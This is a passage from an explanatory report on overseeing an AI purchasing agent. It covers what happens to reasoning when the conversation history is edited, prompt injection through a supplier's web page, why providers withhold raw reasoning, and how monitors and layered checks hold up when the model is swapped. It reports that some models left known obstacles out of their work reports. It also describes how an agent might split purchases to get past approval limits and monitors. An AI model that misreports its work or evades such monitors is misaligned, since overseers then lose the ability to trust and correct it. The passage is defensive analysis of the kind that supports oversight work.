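- It moves to a less capable model in the same family, perhaps to save money on an easy step. Moving to a more capable one keeps the reasoning.
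- It reuses the items for another organisation.
- With GPT-6.2 and later models, it changes the identifier of the end user, or it inserts or edits anything that came before the reasoning.

The rule about edits affects defences against prompt injection. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a supplier's page at step 3, and the orchestrator detects an injection in it at step 6. If the orchestrator rewrites the page in the history, the API removes the reasoning that the model generated after reading it. The company may well want this, since the injection could have influenced that reasoning. But an orchestrator that shortens old tool results to save tokens would also lose reasoning, with no gain in security. Deleting an entire item or adding a new one at the end doesn't by itself trigger the removal, so the end is the best place for a reminder of the user's goal.

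The API can report which items it removed and why. These reports belong in the execution trace, because an agent that loses its reasoning halfway through a purchase may plan the remaining steps differently.

There is little evidence on how much the loss matters. In 2025, OpenAI found that returning the reasoning items improved results on SWE-bench by about 3%. The models have changed a lot since then, and the share of bug reports an agent resolves doesn't measure whether it kept to its plan.

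### Why providers withhold reasoning

Reasoning text can help a competitor train a rival model. In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) explains that reasoning is especially valuable for this because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI says its main concern is safety, because a student could learn the teacher's skill at attacking software but not its safeguards, and then help with attacks that the teacher would refuse.

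OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's exact reasoning helps student models that all started from the same pretrained model. Some students learned only from what users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions), while others also had the exact reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (2026), the students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks and kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning.

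This supports OpenAI's case for secrecy, but it also gives reason to doubt that summaries are good enough for monitoring. If a student learns more from the full text, the summary must have left something out. The study doesn't address whether a monitor would need what was left out.

OpenAI strengthened its protections against recovering a model's reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, an automated system tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. It succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning generated in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports. People with more time may find attacks that OpenAI's system didn't. The threat seems real, since OpenAI says it acted against thousands to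 tens of thousands of accounts a week this year over unauthorised distillation.

A company that asked its agent to repeat its reasoning for an audit would presumably run into the same protections. It can still ask the agent to explain an order, but the explanation is written for a reader and is further from the computation than the raw text. OpenAI acknowledges in its overview of the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by thezvi, that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

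Outside evaluators may get more access than customers, though with conditions. AISI could use full reasoning, but OpenAI temporarily asked it to process that reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this weakened the evaluations. The request also kept AISI from trying another company's monitor on the records where OpenAI's monitor had missed more violations because it read the reasoning.

### What survives a change of model

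Suppose the purchasing agent orders eight laptops while running on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the orchestrator then passes the rest of the task to an open-weight model. The rule that a second order to the same supplier needs a manager's approval still works, because the orchestrator applies it to its own record of tool calls, which doesn't depend on which model requested them. Soteria's monitor and AESP's running totals would also keep working for the same reason, provided the record is outside the conversation and the tools keep the same names and arguments.

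Provenance tracking, such as CaMeL's tags, also carries over. The interpreter stores the tags, so a supplier's page remains untrusted whichever model reads it. The weak point is the handover, because the second model can't use Astra's encrypted reasoning and the orchestrator may ask Astra to summarize the work so far. If Astra has read the supplier's page, an injection there could have shaped the summary, so the summary needs the same tags as the page. Without them, the attacker's text would reach the new planner as trusted instructions, much as it did when agents passed work to one another in the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

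These checks keep their guarantees after the switch, but the new model may complete fewer tasks under them. Other checks can stop working properly even if their code doesn't change.

An LLM judge's prompt needs retesting whenever the judge model or the agent model changes. AlignmentCheck's prompt worked tolerably with a large judge, but smaller judges given the same job flagged far too much harmless work. Changing the agent can also make an existing judge less reliable, for example if the new agent gives no reasons for its tool calls and the previous one always did.

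Monitor thresholds are just as sensitive to a change of model. Suppose a monitor scores every action from 0 to 100 for suspicion and holds those above 80. With the old model, 1% of harmless actions scored above 80. If the new model writes more hesitantly and 3% of its harmless actions score above 80, a million harmless actions produce 30,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the company would then have to measure again how many real violations the monitor misses.

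Monitors that read a model's reasoning are the hardest to move between providers. After a switch, they may receive a summary instead of the full text. Even the full text can change in character, as AISI found when its search tools missed statements in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Staying with one provider doesn't avoid the problem. After testing Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for ways to audit a model beyond examining its chain of thought.

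### What developers test

Agent developers seem to do little of this testing. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks and Agentic Applications* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications. The planning component, which relies on the model, received less than 5% of the testing effort, while tools and workflows together received more than 70%. Prompts appeared in only about 1% of tests.

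This is because a test of a payment tool can require the same output every time, while a planner may solve the same task in several acceptable ways, so its developer has to run it repeatedly and decide what counts as a failure. The figures cover only open-source projects, and companies may test their planners privately. Still, swapping the model changes the planning but not the tools, and the existing tests mostly cover the tools.

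### Combining layers by the chain rule

A company with several checks will want to know how safe they make the agent together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, proposes giving each layer of checks a contract that states what the layer assumes, what it guarantees and how often the guarantee holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

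Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring water to anyone who needs it. The first layer compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the home's policies, and rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period. The second checks whether the robot may act in the current situation, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and stops the robot when someone steps into the corridor.

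For two layers with guarantees Γ₁ and Γ₂, the chain rule of probability gives

Pr(safe) = Pr(Γ₁) · Pr(Γ₂ | Γ₁)

The second factor, Pr(Γ₂ | Γ₁), is the probability that the second guarantee holds in runs where the first one does. In the laptop case, the first layer might guarantee that the plan follows company policy, and the second that the supplier's prices and terms are what the plan assumes. Suppose the first guarantee holds in 95% of runs and the second in 90%. If the layers fail independently, both guarantees hold in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of runs. But if the second layer fails in every run where the first one fails, Pr(Γ₂ | Γ₁) is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and both guarantees hold in 90% of runs.

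Shared failures therefore help slightly when every layer has to work, but they do a lot of harm when two monitors look for the same violation and the company relies on at least one of them to catch it. If the first monitor misses 5% of violations and the second misses 10%, then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of violations get past both when their errors are independent. That rises to 5% if the second monitor misses everything the first one misses.

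| Relation between failures | Safe runs, if both layers must hold | Missed violations, if one monitor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 85% | 0% |
| They are independent | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| They coincide as often as possible | 90% | 5% |

A company that wrongly assumed the two monitors fail independently would expect five out of 1,000 attempts to split a purchase to get past both, when the real number could be 50. Two monitors built on the same model are likely to share errors. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different LLMs in different layers, but they warn that some correlation would remain because leading models share much of their training data. An LLM monitor is better paired with a program that adds up orders, since the program doesn't read the agent's arguments.

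The paper gives two formulas for the probability that all three of the robot's layers hold and calls both exact, but they yield 82.6% and 85.7%, so the illustrative inputs must be inconsistent. A third formula, which the paper presents as a lower bound, gives 83.0%, more than the first "exact" value. It starts from 1, subtracts each layer's failure rate and adds back the rate at which each pair fails together. It therefore counts a run in which all three layers fail as 1 − 3 + 3 = 1, or safe. The formula is actually an upper bound, so using it to certify a system could overstate the system's safety.

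The chain rule is sound. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the structure of the contracts carries over when a company replaces the model, but the company has to estimate every probability again from new runs. To show with 95% confidence that a layer fails in fewer than 1% of runs, it needs about 300 independent runs without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Four models would need about 1,200 runs. Longer runs don't reduce the number much, because each step depends on the earlier ones and so doesn't count as an independent test.

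Bensalem and colleagues also argue that any safe agent needs at least three layers. Their proof starts from three requirements, one for each layer, and the third concerns how a physical system moves while it acts. A purchasing agent doesn't control a physical system, so the three-layer minimum seems less relevant to it than the advice to check a plan before it starts and check the world again before each action. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts don't cover usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action would satisfy them.

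### Disclosure and confidentiality

Customers can measure most of these probabilities themselves, but they can't measure how well a monitor would do with reasoning they never receive. Some proposals would have developers publish measurements instead of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want developers to release monitorability results with each model, and Redwood Research wants independently verified reports on how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. The most useful addition for a model-agnostic orchestrator would be separate scores for monitors that see only summaries, which are all that most customers get. The scores would have to come from the same tests for every provider, or the orchestrator couldn't use them to choose between models.

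Distillation is the strongest argument for keeping the text itself confidential, and it applies even if every customer is honest, because text in a customer's logs can leak or be passed on. A second argument is that if customers read the raw reasoning, a provider would be tempted to train it to look careful and polite, which could hide bad behaviour instead of correcting it. Too much detail about the monitors could also help an attacker, or a model that has read about them, avoid detection.

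None of these arguments justifies withholding test scores, but they make it unlikely that closed providers will release raw reasoning to everyone. AISI's experience suggests that restricted access for evaluators also has drawbacks.

A provider could instead run a monitor on the raw reasoning and return only the verdict. The customer would supply its rules, such as the $10,000 approval limit, and receive a warning if the reasoning mentioned a way around them. The customer couldn't inspect the evidence behind a warning and would have to trust the provider's monitor, which might have the same blind spots as the agent. But a warning that the agent had mentioned avoiding approval for the laptop orders would be enough to bring in a manager, and it would give a rival almost nothing to train on.
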